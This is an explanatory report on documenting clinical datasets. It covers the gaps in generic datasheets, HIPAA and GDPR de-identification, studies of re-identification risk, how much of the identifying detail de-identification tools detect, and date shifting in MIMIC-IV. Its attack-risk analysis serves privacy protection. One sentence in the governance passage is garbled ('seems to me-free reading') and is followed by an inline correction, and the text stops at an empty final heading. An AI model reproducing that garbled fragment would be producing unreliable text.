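# Documenting Clinical Datasets: What Generic Datasheets Leave Out

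## What does a generic datasheet ask, and how does a clinical dataset differ?

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about it: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suited for and who maintains it. Its readers are mostly people who had no part in creating the dataset, mainly researchers and engineers who want to train or test a machine-learning model on it. Models tend to perform poorly when the data they are used on differ from their training data, and nobody can detect every such difference from the data file alone. For example, a column of ones and zeros headed "pneumonia" looks the same whether a panel of radiologists or a billing department filled it in.

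The term "datasheet" comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended usage. An engineer can use the sheet to check whether a capacitor suits a circuit before buying one. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same practice for machine learning, which had no standard way to document its data. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and refined the questions over roughly two years. Their generic template is meant for all kinds of data, including photographs, film reviews and hospital files.

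Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets to give a dataset's users the information they need to decide whether to use it, and to encourage its makers to reflect on their own assumptions as they write. They oppose generating datasheets automatically, even though it would be convenient, because the makers would miss that reflection.

### The seven groups of questions

The questions follow the life of a dataset. Those on motivation cover its purpose, makers and funders. Composition, the longest group, covers what a single entry (an "instance") represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what labels, gaps and errors they have, and whether the data could identify or upset anyone. The questions on collection cover how the makers acquired the data, who did the work and for what pay, over what period, and whether the people described knew and consented. Those on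 preprocessing, cleaning and labelling cover what the makers then did to the data and whether they kept a copy of the raw data. The questions on uses cover the tasks the dataset has been used for, could be used for and should not be used for. Distribution covers licences and legal restrictions, and maintenance covers hosting, corrections, updates and what happens to older versions.

Four of these questions matter most for clinical data, and their exact wording is important:

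- On identifiability, Gebru and colleagues ask "Is it possible to identify individuals", either directly or in combination with other data, and add "If so, please describe how."
- On labels, the values that a model learns to predict or that a tester checks it against, they ask "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" If there is, they want a description.
- On gaps, they ask "Is any information missing from individual instances?" and, if so, why. A rider leaves out information that somebody removed on purpose but lets in redacted text, a distinction that a hospital blacking out names in its notes would find hard to apply.
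- On time, they ask "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" and whether that period matches the one in which the data came into being. A recent crawl of old news articles is their example of a mismatch.

In the fill-in version of the template, Gebru and colleagues explain that they worded all the questions to discourage yes/no answers. But the question about whether the data could identify people requires a description only if the answer is "yes". The maker of a de-identified hospital dataset will want to answer "no", and can do so without explanation.

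An earlier version of the datasheet template had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams at technology companies tended to leave it blank, so Gebru and colleagues moved its contents into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that dataset creators could answer without making a legal judgment. The template therefore includes a question about whether people in the data could be identified, but none about which rule was used to classify the data as de-identified.

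Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two nonmedical datasets. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs of people. The other was Pang and Lee's polarity dataset, a set of film reviews sorted into positive and negative. The questions fit the film reviews closely. Each instance is one review, and its label comes from the reviewer's star rating. On a five-star scale, four or more stars make a review positive and two or fewer make it negative. In a January 2020 draft of their paper, they answered the question about missing information for this dataset with "Everything is included. No data is missing." They gave the collection period as "Unknown", which matters little for research on film reviews.

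### How a clinical record comes about

A clinical record is the data that a health service keeps on a patient in the course of care and billing, now usually in an electronic health record (EHR). Much of what researchers know about using such records for machine learning comes from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of datasets. Its recent versions come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The first contained monitor signals from about 90 patients, and MIMIC-III, which is still widely used, covers more than 40,000 patients. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 people seen in the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2022. Researchers can link these patients' data to separate collections of notes and chest X-rays.

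According to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), most of the data come from routine care and the activities around it, such as monitoring, orders and billing. Hospital staff did not write these records for research, and the paper calls the quality of data collection "understandably peripheral" to looking after patients.

A single drug can create several entries in a patient's record. A doctor orders it in one part of the computer system, and the pharmacy may add details of the compound. Whoever gives the drug scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the package, which adds another entry. This scan is the evidence that the patient got the drug, since an order proves only that somebody asked for it. In intensive care, staff chart the patient's condition in a second system with its own database. The hospital-wide system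 copies laboratory results into that database, so some values exist twice.

For diagnoses, trained coders read the signed notes and assign codes from a standard list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A hospital can bill up to 39 codes for one stay. The codes are listed in rough order of importance, but Johnson and colleagues warn researchers against relying on that order because the billing department has little reason to get it exactly right.

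Many people contribute to a patient's record, and the data often do not show who they were. In the intensive-care tables of MIMIC-IV, an anonymous number identifies the person who made each entry. Johnson and colleagues point out that for mechanical ventilation, this is the person who documented the procedure, who may not have performed it. Even less information is available for notes. *Clinical Document Metadata Extraction* (2026), a review of research on recovering such details from clinical text, found no public dataset that explicitly labels the author's role or the care setting. Without those labels, a researcher can only sometimes infer from a note's content whether a nurse or a surgeon wrote it.

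Clinical data also have a nested structure that film reviews lack. A patient may have several hospital stays, and each stay may include several periods in intensive care. During each period, staff write notes and take specimens, and one specimen yields several measurements. The question "How many instances are there?" therefore has more than one correct answer. MIMIC-IV has 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive-care stays, and 141,175 of the patients have no hospital stay because the hospital saw them only in its emergency department. What counts as a separate stay is also partly a matter of convention. A patient who leaves intensive care for a planned operation and then returns has two intensive-care stays in the data, as does a patient who moves to a ward, unexpectedly gets worse and returns. Johnson and colleagues found no systematic way to tell the two cases apart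 and left the decision to each researcher. Even a single dose can take up several rows. A 200 mg dose given as two 100 mg units has one row for the whole dose and one for each unit.

This nesting affects testing because two notes about the same patient resemble each other, often down to copied sentences. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model will look better than it is. The generic form has room for this information in its questions on the number of instances "of each type", relationships between instances and recommended splits into training and test data, but no question covers whether the split keeps each patient's data in a single set.

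### The charge against the generic form, and a first reply

Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, put the case against generic documentation most compactly, in the course of proposing a template of their own for clinical text. They describe such text as a mixture of documents that people in different roles produce under time pressure, and they argue that flaws in a dataset's composition, sampling or labels can turn directly into harm to patients. Generic guidance, they write, "does not explicitly address" four matters:

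- the assumptions behind de-identification (the removal or alteration of details that could show whose record it is) and the risk that someone could still work out the patient's identity;
- the way clinical labels come about, including adjudication (a fixed procedure for settling disagreement between labellers), coding systems and the alignment of labels in time;
- missingness, meaning which values are absent, how often and by what process, as a product of the way clinicians document care;
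- governance, by which they mean rules for deployment and updates.

*Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) faults the Gebru template for having no place to record particular categories of bias and for not aligning with regulatory requirements. It also reports finding no documentation scheme adapted to clinical or medical research, although *Healthsheet*, a template for health datasets, was published in 2022.

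The sentence by Imanov and colleagues is literally true. Neither "de-identification" nor "adjudication" appears in the generic questions, and medicine appears only in examples, such as doctor–patient confidentiality. But the claim depends heavily on the word "explicitly". The form does include questions about whether anyone could identify the individuals, whether there is a label, and what is missing and why. Another question, in the collection group, covers whether the makers observed the data directly or derived them from other data and, if they derived them, whether and how they checked the result. A conscientious hospital could explain there that its labels are billing codes and that two doctors reviewed a sample of them.

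The complaint about governance seems to me-free reading the weakest of the four, at least as a complaint about datasheets.

 

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read: "The complaint about governance is the weakest of the four, at least as a complaint about datasheets."]

The generic form covers ethical review, consent and its withdrawal, limits on how long the makers may keep the data, errata, updates and old versions. It does not cover the supervision of a model after a hospital starts using it, but that belongs in the model's documentation. Imanov and colleagues' sentence is about both datasheets and model cards (the equivalent documents for trained models), and its point about supervision fits model cards better.

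In the January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues called their questions neither complete nor prescriptive. They expected dataset makers in different fields to change the questions, because the most important facts about a dataset "may be domain-specific and not captured by our questions". They named medicine among the fields with their own documentation practices, which a datasheet could incorporate. They also said that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity. A dataset has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a hospital may truthfully state that its pneumonia label is a billing code without establishing that the patients with the code had pneumonia. In the final 2021 text, Gebru and colleagues dropped the remark on construct validity and the word "complete", but still described the questions as not prescriptive and expected datasheets to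 vary by domain.

A dataset's maker can answer every question in the template truthfully, in one line each, and still leave a clinical user knowing too little. This is a fairer criticism than saying the template lacks certain questions, since its authors told people to add them. Suppose a hospital releases records of past stays so that others can train a model to detect pneumonia. The answers in this table are invented.

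| Matter | Invented answer | What a clinical user still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | "No. We de-identified the records." | Which details the hospital removed, who checked the notes, and how likely it is that someone could still identify a patient |
| Label | "Yes. Each stay has the label pneumonia or no pneumonia." | Whether a doctor, a billing coder or a program chose the label, and what happened when two people disagreed |
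| Missing information | "Yes. Some blood results are missing because nobody ordered the test." | Whether doctors skipped the test because the patient looked well, and which blanks have some other cause |
| Period of collection | "January 2015 to December 2019." | At what point in a stay each diagnosis entered the record, and whether the dates in the files are the real ones |

A generic datasheet leaves room for long answers. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) is an entire paper devoted to a generic datasheet for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. But some published datasheets give short answers. *EHRSQL* (2023), a test of how well models turn questions about patients into database queries, answers the question on identifiability by saying that the source datasets were already de-identified and that the makers "further corrupted patient-specific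 information" to rule out "any chance" of recovering an identity. The answer doesn't describe the method or estimate the risk.

*EHRNoteQA* (2024) is a set of test questions about hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. In its datasheet, the answer on sampling is "The dataset contains all instances of the data," which is true if an instance is a test question. A clinician would rather know how *EHRNoteQA* selected its patients from the 145,915 in MIMIC-IV who have discharge summaries. Clinical data is nested, in this case as questions about summaries that belong to patients, so an answer can be correct about the questions and still omit how the patients were selected.

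A form written for health data does not prevent this by itself. In *Healthsheet*'s worked example for MIMIC-III, the answer on missing information is that protected health information was removed from free-text fields such as physician notes. That does not explain why one patient has a blood lactate result and the next has none.

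## How much protection does "de-identified" promise?

When a hospital answers the generic datasheet's question on identifiability with "No. We de-identified the records", it is usually reporting a legal status. If an American hospital de-identifies records by one of two approved methods, federal health-privacy law stops applying to the result. Someone may still be able to re-identify a record, meaning work out whose it is. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, says of both methods that "Although the risk is very small, it is not zero". The risk depends on what an attacker knows and on how many identifying details the hospital's software missed, and the hospital's answer covers neither.

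### Two routes in American law

The rule is part of the regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and its current text is in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household. These include names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also remove places smaller than a state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages above 89 become "90 or older". The last item is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

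The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. In HHS's example, a hospital has actual knowledge if it knows that a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. The condition is narrow, and only having read studies about re-identification does not count, because Safe Harbor is supposed to be simple to apply. The method assumes almost nothing about an attacker, so the list of identifiers to remove is the same whether the recipient is a supervised student or a company that owns a large consumer database.

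Expert determination requires a person with statistical experience to find that the risk is "very small" that an "anticipated recipient" could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small", but it describes three conditions for linking a record to a name. The details must be unique to one person, another source must list names with the same details, and there must be a way to connect the two. The combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half. The price of the other source also matters. In HHS's example, North Carolina's voter list is free and Wisconsin's costs over $15,000.

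An expert can therefore approve the same file for a vetted university team but not for open download, so a datasheet that reports "expert determination" is incomplete unless it names the anticipated recipient. Some experts also set an expiry date because computing power and public data change, though the rule does not require one. The expert must document the methods and results, so the hospital already has most of what a datasheet would need about the determination. HHS can ask to see that document, but the rule does not give the dataset's users the same right.

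Once either procedure has de-identified the data, HIPAA no longer restricts what the holder does with it, and recipients don't have to sign anything. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (2021), Stanford professor of medicine Nigam Shah objects that companies can then buy and sell the records, and that the only protection left is the recipient's promise not to re-identify anyone.

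Many research files fit better into a different category, the limited data set. According to the eCFR text, a limited data set may keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes, but it remains protected health information, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. If a file described as "de-identified under Safe Harbor" contains real admission dates, it may actually be a limited data set.

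### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no category called "de-identified". Data are pseudonymised if someone has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately. They are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by any means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Lawyers long disagreed about whether pseudonymised data count as anonymous for a recipient who does not have the key.

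The EU's highest court addressed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, the SRB replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB had broken its duty to inform.

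The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its press release on the judgment (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025) that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. It sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interprets a regulation that covers only EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR has identical definitions. In November 2025, as part of its "digital omnibus" package, the European Commission proposed adding a similar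 test to the GDPR, under which whether data are personal depends on who holds them.

This means that the same coded file can be personal data when a hospital holds it but fall outside data protection law when held by a partner who has no realistic way to identify anyone. It also means that the American and European terms are not equivalent. HIPAA allows a hospital to keep a code that links de-identified records back to its patients, but in European terms that hospital holds pseudonymised personal data.

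### What scrubbed notes still reveal

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at New York University tested how much notes still reveal about a patient's identity after a hospital removes the Safe Harbor identifiers. They start from the observation that who a patient is affects the whole note, including the parts a hospital may keep. In their invented example, a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Even without the birth date or ZIP code, a reader can infer that the patient is a woman who probably lives in a well-off area.

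Researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system, and removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used program that finds them using rules and word lists. They then trained a separate language model to predict each of six attributes from the de-identified notes: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance (public or private) and neighbourhood income (above or below the median), and the year and month of the note. Together, these attributes roughly approximate sex, birth date and ZIP code. All six models did better than chance, even when trained on only 1,000 examples, and the model for sex was right more than 99.7% of the time.

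The simulated attacker uses the predictions to pick out a group of matching people from a list of patients, then chooses one of them at random:

P(re-identified) = P(right group) × P(right person within the group)

The attacker can accept several guesses for an attribute, such as the two most likely boroughs. The group is then more likely to include the patient, but it is also larger, so a random pick from it is less likely to be right. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of settings, and the highest risk was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. For an attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common values, the risk was at most 0.0091%, or about 1 in 11,000.

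They also tested which parts of a note reveal the borough, using AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model scored 58.57 with the diagnosis alone, 78.35 with scrubbed notes and 82.78 with the original notes. They conclude from the small gap between the last two scores that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

That conclusion is too strong. Knowing a patient's borough does not identify the patient, and a model that scores only 82.78 on the original notes either rarely saw an address or used addresses poorly. Because that score is so low, a model given scrubbed notes can easily come close to it. The conclusion also depends on Philter having removed everything on the list, but other tests show that Philter misses many names.

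### How far the 0.34% figure applies

The attacker in the NYU study has a complete list of the patients, with all six attributes for each. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have only part of it. An outsider with a voter list would not know who had been a patient at NYU Langone, so they would have to search the whole city.

The risk depends heavily on the length of the list. The attack covered about 17,000 patients, the tenth of the cohort set aside for testing, and the result for guessing suggests that the list was about that long. If the list were ten times as long with the same mix of people, ten times as many would match each prediction, and the highest risk would fall from 0.34% to about 0.034%. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply the 0.34% to the 278 million urban residents of the United States and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. Under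 their own formula, if the models stayed equally accurate, the expected number of correct matches would stay at about 58 (0.34% of 17,000) however long the list became.

Another problem is that the estimated chance of finding the right group is the product of the success rates for the six attributes, which is correct only if success on one is unrelated to success on the others. Suppose one model gets the borough right for half the notes and another gets the insurance right for half. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if both succeed on the same notes, perhaps because those notes are longer, and zero if they succeed on different notes. The error could go in either direction, and counting how often all six predictions were right at once would have avoided it.

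Some design choices in the study make the attack weaker than it could be. The models have 110 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards, and the attacker picks at random from the group without looking for further clues. Because of this random pick, Jiang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound, which is fair only if the attacker has the patient list.

Because of the attributes chosen, the study is also partly a test of how much information Safe Harbor permits. Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove sex, year or type of insurance, and it lets them release the three-digit ZIP code, which in New York City largely reveals the borough. Anyone with a Safe Harbor table that included these columns would know four of the six attributes without using a language model.

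### Higher and lower estimates

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, found a much higher rate with notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. They trained a model to match scrubbed notes to patient profiles. Even when the strongest masking blacked out more than 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of notes to the right person among several thousand. But this attacker has an unusual amount of data, with profiles that can include addresses, birth dates and record numbers, and tens of thousands of other notes scrubbed by the same tool.

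Morris and colleagues also picked notes that were rich in identifying details. When they took the first note for each patient, their model reached only 5%. Choosing richer notes and letting the model read more of each raised this to about 90% before masking. In one successful match after heavy masking, the patient's age, sex and city were enough. Safe Harbor requires the removal of cities, so that match points to an identifier the software missed rather than a weakness in Safe Harbor's list.

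Attackers can sometimes re-identify patients using news reports instead of a patient list. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney used news reports to look for 81 named patients in hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data had no names or addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Sweeney found a unique match for 35 of the 81. People whose injuries or illnesses make the news are easier to find than most patients, so this match rate is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

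Evidence that re-identification risk is low comes mainly from data de-identified to a recognised standard. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues found only one published attack on health data de-identified this way, and it succeeded for 0.013% of records. The attack was on tabular data, so it is weak evidence about free-text notes, which contain far more incidental detail.

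All of these figures give the chance that a re-identification attempt succeeds. The overall risk also depends on how likely anyone is to try, which access controls can reduce. A hospital that checks users' credentials and makes them sign an agreement will probably face fewer attempts and can penalize users it catches. But the notes remain just as identifiable, so an estimate that relies on these controls no longer holds if the hospital later posts the same file for open download.

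### Identifiers that software misses

The risk is higher if the software leaves listed identifiers in the notes. The usual measure is recall, the share of identifiers that a tool finds. Precision is the share of removed items that were identifiers, and a tool with low precision also deletes clinical content.

Palacios and colleagues compared tools on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in them. The prompt for the large language models listed the Safe Harbor categories.

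| System | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Fixed rules | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Stanford TiDE | De-identification system | 75.9% | about 80% |
| spaCy with patterns | General-purpose name finder with fixed rules | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII | Model trained to find personal details | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large language model | 93.1% | about 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |
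| Kimi K2.5 | Large language model | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Large language model | 98.3% | 69.8% |

TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers, but Palacios and colleagues withheld it to give every system the same input. This may have made little difference to TiDE's recall, which was about 97% with or without the list on another 49 notes from the same hospital.

These overall figures mostly reflect dates, which made up 72.1% of the identifiers. TiDE found every medical record number, but only 65.0% of places, 47.9% of telephone numbers and 15.7% of other unique identifiers, such as internal codes. The best language models found only 50% to 78% of that last group. The notes with identifiers had about 55 each, so even a tool with 97% recall would miss one or two per note on average.

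The human reference was incomplete as well. The language models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. Many were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital, building names and operating room codes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then marked the confirmed terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which raised the number of marked identifiers in those notes from 1,531 to 1,758.

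A tool that removed 97% of the original 1,531 identifiers and none of the 227 additions would have found about 1,485 of 1,758, for a true recall of about 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost the same drop. With the basic prompt, its recall on these ten notes was 97.2% under the old reference and 84.7% under the new one. Adding the missing categories to the prompt raised it to 98.0%.

Palacios and colleagues point out that the drop would be smaller in typical notes, since they picked these ten for their disagreements. They also looked for only 22 local terms, all of which the models had flagged, so other identifiers could still be missing from the reference.

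It is also debatable whether every addition is an identifier. Of the 227, 209 were place or institution terms. Palacios and colleagues count them under the Safe Harbor catch-all because a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a date could together single out a child. But HHS does not require hospitals to remove the names of care providers. If a dataset's maker has publicly named the hospital, an attacker learns nothing new from the letters "TCH", though they might from the name of a specific clinic or building. A recall figure therefore means little unless the maker also explains what counted as an identifier.

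### Why recall from another hospital is a poor guide

In a set of intensive-care nursing notes, a trained model found 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) report these figures in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, after running six programs on six collections of notes. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites the comparison as an example of a tool failing on unfamiliar notes, but the full results are less favourable to dictionaries.

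| Share of names found | Trained model (RoBERTa) | PyDeID (dictionaries and rules) | PhysioNet-deid (dictionaries and rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the 2014 i2b2 benchmark | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| Nursing notes, Boston | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| Discharge summaries from the 2006 i2b2 benchmark | 63% | 47% | 39% |
| Radiology reports, Toronto | 14% | 57% | 50% |

The trained model had learned from the 2014 benchmark. The developers of both dictionary tools had worked with notes from the Boston hospital where the nursing notes come from, so the tools scored their 97% on a kind of note their developers already knew. Neither tool did nearly as well on the Toronto reports. Philter, the program in the NYU study, found 90% of names in the 2014 records but only 48% in the 2006 summaries. The nursing-note result also rests on few patient names. Of the 228 words marked as names or parts of names,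 only 22 belonged to patients, and most of the rest belonged to staff, whose names Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove.

Newer models have the same difficulty with local details. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Stanford notes. The model found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but 39% in the 2014 benchmark. None of the four large language models they tested on the Stanford notes found more than 66% of locations, although such models do well on dates and telephone numbers.

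The way identifiers are counted can also change the measured recall. Burkin counts an identifier as found if a tool removes any part of it, so a tool that removes a first name and leaves the surname would get full credit. By this measure, Philter found 99.4% of the identifiers in a set of discharge summaries, but it covered only 83.3% of the identifiers' characters. Burkin's own most cautious setup missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in the Boston nursing notes, but its precision was just 54%. He still advises hospitals to measure recall on a sample of their own notes.

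### What a datasheet should state

For clinical records, a useful answer to the question on identifiability would cover five things:

- The legal basis, with its date. For an expert determination, this includes the anticipated recipient and any expiry date. For European data, it includes who holds the key and for whom the data count as anonymous.
- The method and its version, including what the maker put in place of the identifiers and whether people checked the result. Posada and colleagues do this well: they explain how they replaced names and record numbers, and by how many days they shifted the dates. For a hosted language model, the maker should also give the exact model identifier and the dates of use, as Palacios and colleagues do, because a provider can change the model without changing its name.
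- The assumed attacker, meaning what the maker supposed a recipient would know and which lists or databases the recipient could reach.
- Recall by type of identifier on a sample of the maker's own notes, with the counts, the definition of an identifier and the rule for partial removals. Counts matter because small samples prove little. If a tool finds all of 100 patient names, it could still be missing up to about 3% of names overall.
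- The access terms, including who may get the data and whether they must agree not to re-identify anyone.

All of this fits in a short paragraph. An invented example:

"We de-identified the notes under Safe Harbor in March 2026 with version 2.1 of our scrubbing program. Two nurses then checked 500 randomly chosen notes. The program had fully removed 412 of 416 patient names, 2,950 of 3,010 dates and 81 of 100 telephone and pager numbers. We corrected the notes we checked, but similar errors will remain in the others. We counted building names as identifiers, but not the name of the hospital. We assumed that a user could search public records but would not have our patient list. Users must complete privacy training and sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone."

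## What does de-identification change in the data?

De-identification often does the most damage to dates, because Safe Harbor permits nothing more specific than the year. A researcher studying a drug's side effects has to know whether a rash appeared before or after the first dose, and the year alone is rarely enough to tell.

### How date shifting works

Date shifting hides the real dates of each patient's events but keeps their order and the time between them. The dataset's maker draws a random number of days for each patient and adds it to every date in that patient's record. Johnson and colleagues did this for MIMIC-IV, with offsets that put every date between 2100 and 2200. Two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. But because each patient has a separate offset, two patients with admissions in "2130" may have been in the hospital years apart.

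Three columns in MIMIC-IV give back some of the calendar. For each patient, they hold one shifted year (the anchor year), the real three-year period it belongs to, and the patient's age in that year. The MIMIC documentation works through an example:

- A patient has an anchor year of 2153, a year group of 2008–2010 and an age of 60.
- The year 2153 therefore stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010, and the patient was 60 in that year.
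- An admission in 2154 came a year later, so it happened in 2009–2011.
- An admission in 2155 happened in 2010–2012.

The 2154 admission could fall in either the 2008–2010 or the 2011–2013 year group. A researcher who assigns every stay to its patient's year group will put some stays in the wrong period.

Three-year periods are too coarse for studying an epidemic. The last group, 2020–2022, covers most of the COVID-19 pandemic, but researchers can't plot weekly admissions from it. The review *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out that separate offsets also hinder research on crowding, because a researcher can't tell which patients were waiting on the same day.

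A change of coding system is easier to handle. American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the 2014–2016 group, but MIMIC-IV records the ICD version of each diagnosis code. Other changes aren't labelled this way. Researchers can see gradual drift in clinical practice by comparing 2008–2010 with 2017–2019, but they can't tell whether an abrupt change coincided with, say, the new definition of sepsis published in February 2016.

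How much a date shift damages the data depends on its size and on the research question. Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, tested this on 3.95 million hospital stays in the Paris region. With one random offset per patient of up to 7 days either way, weekly counts of flu and bronchiolitis stays barely changed. Larger offsets flattened the seasonal peaks. Survival results for pancreatic cancer remained reliable with offsets of up to 100 days. Using one offset per patient preserves the intervals between a patient's events, but some diagnoses and deaths move across the study's start or end date and drop out. Cohen and colleagues also tested a separate offset for each hospital stay, which could reverse the order of two stays, and they advise against this for survival studies.

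A dataset's creators can also choose date offsets that preserve more calendar information. The MIMIC-III offsets preserved the day of the week and the approximate season. Johnson and colleagues describe the MIMIC-IV offset only as random and measured in days, so a user shouldn't assume that weekend or winter effects remain in the data.

### Other ways to hide dates

A simple shift can leak information at the ends of a dataset. Suppose the offsets run from 1 to 366 days and the real data stop on 31 December 2014. A shifted date of 1 January 2016 is then possible only with the maximum offset, which reveals that patient's real dates. *Preserving temporal relations in clinical data while maintaining privacy* (Hripcsak, Mirhaji and colleagues, 2016) proposes a fix called Shift and Truncate. After shifting, the maker deletes every event whose new date falls in the first 366 days of the dataset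 or after its real end. In the paper's example, a patient has events on 1 March and 1 November 2014 and an offset of 300 days. The first event moves to 26 December 2014 and stays, but the second moves to 28 August 2015 and is left out until a later update reaches that date.

This removes about half a year of data per patient at each end, and a new epidemic will be underrepresented. A user who doesn't know about the rule could also mistake the gap for a sign that the patient stopped needing care. Hripcsak and colleagues add that the maker must give a mother and her baby the same offset or delete the link between them. Any shift can also move a diagnosis code to a date when it wasn't valid.

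The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), a public collection of scans, counts days from an event instead. For clinical-trial scans, TCIA's *De-identification of DICOM dates* gives this formula:

new date = 1 January 1960 + (scan date − registration date)

De-identification can shift each patient's dates so that registration for a trial falls on 1 January 1960. A patient who registered on 27 March 2018 and had a scan two days later then gets a scan date of 3 January 1960. The year 1960 is arbitrary, but it makes dates that the software failed to change easy to spot. Aligning all patients to registration suits follow-up studies. It also removes the real calendar year, so researchers can't use these dates to check whether results drifted as scanners improved.

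A fourth option is to shift every date in the dataset by the same secret amount, which *How does date-rounding affect phylodynamic inference for public health?* discusses for virus genomes from an outbreak. The shift keeps the order of cases across patients, but anyone who learns one real date can work out all the others.

| Scheme | Intervals within a patient | Order across patients | Season | Calendar year |
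|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the year | Lost | By year only | Lost | Kept |
| One offset per patient (MIMIC-IV) | Kept | By three-year period only | Depends on the offsets | Three-year range |
| Shift and Truncate, up to 366 days | Kept, with events cut at both ends | Lost within about a year | Lost | Approximate |
| Days from an event (TCIA) | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| One offset for the whole dataset | Kept | Kept | Pattern kept, months hidden | Lost |

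### Patients over 89

Safe Harbor groups the ages of very old patients because they are rare enough to stand out. In the Paris data, the share of unique records was 29% higher among patients aged 90 or over than in the whole population.

MIMIC-IV gives everyone who was over 89 in their anchor year an age of 91. Patients of 90 and 104 look the same, so researchers cannot study whether a risk keeps rising after 90. Ages at later stays are more confusing because researchers usually calculate them by adding the years since the anchor year to the anchor age. A result of 92 is correct for a patient who was 89 in the anchor year, three years earlier, but a patient who was 100 in the anchor year would also appear as 92 one year later. There seems to be no published measurement of how much this distorts research on the very old.

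Another scheme, from a forum thread called *ETL Process for persons over age 89*, moves a patient's birth date forward by a year on each birthday from the 90th, so the patient's recorded age stays at 89. This is worse for research because it mixes the patient in with people who really are 89, whereas a recorded age of 91 at least flags the patient as over 89, and because it changes the patient's age at earlier events. For a patient who is now 95, an operation at 80 would appear to have happened at 74.

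### Blanks and substitutes in notes

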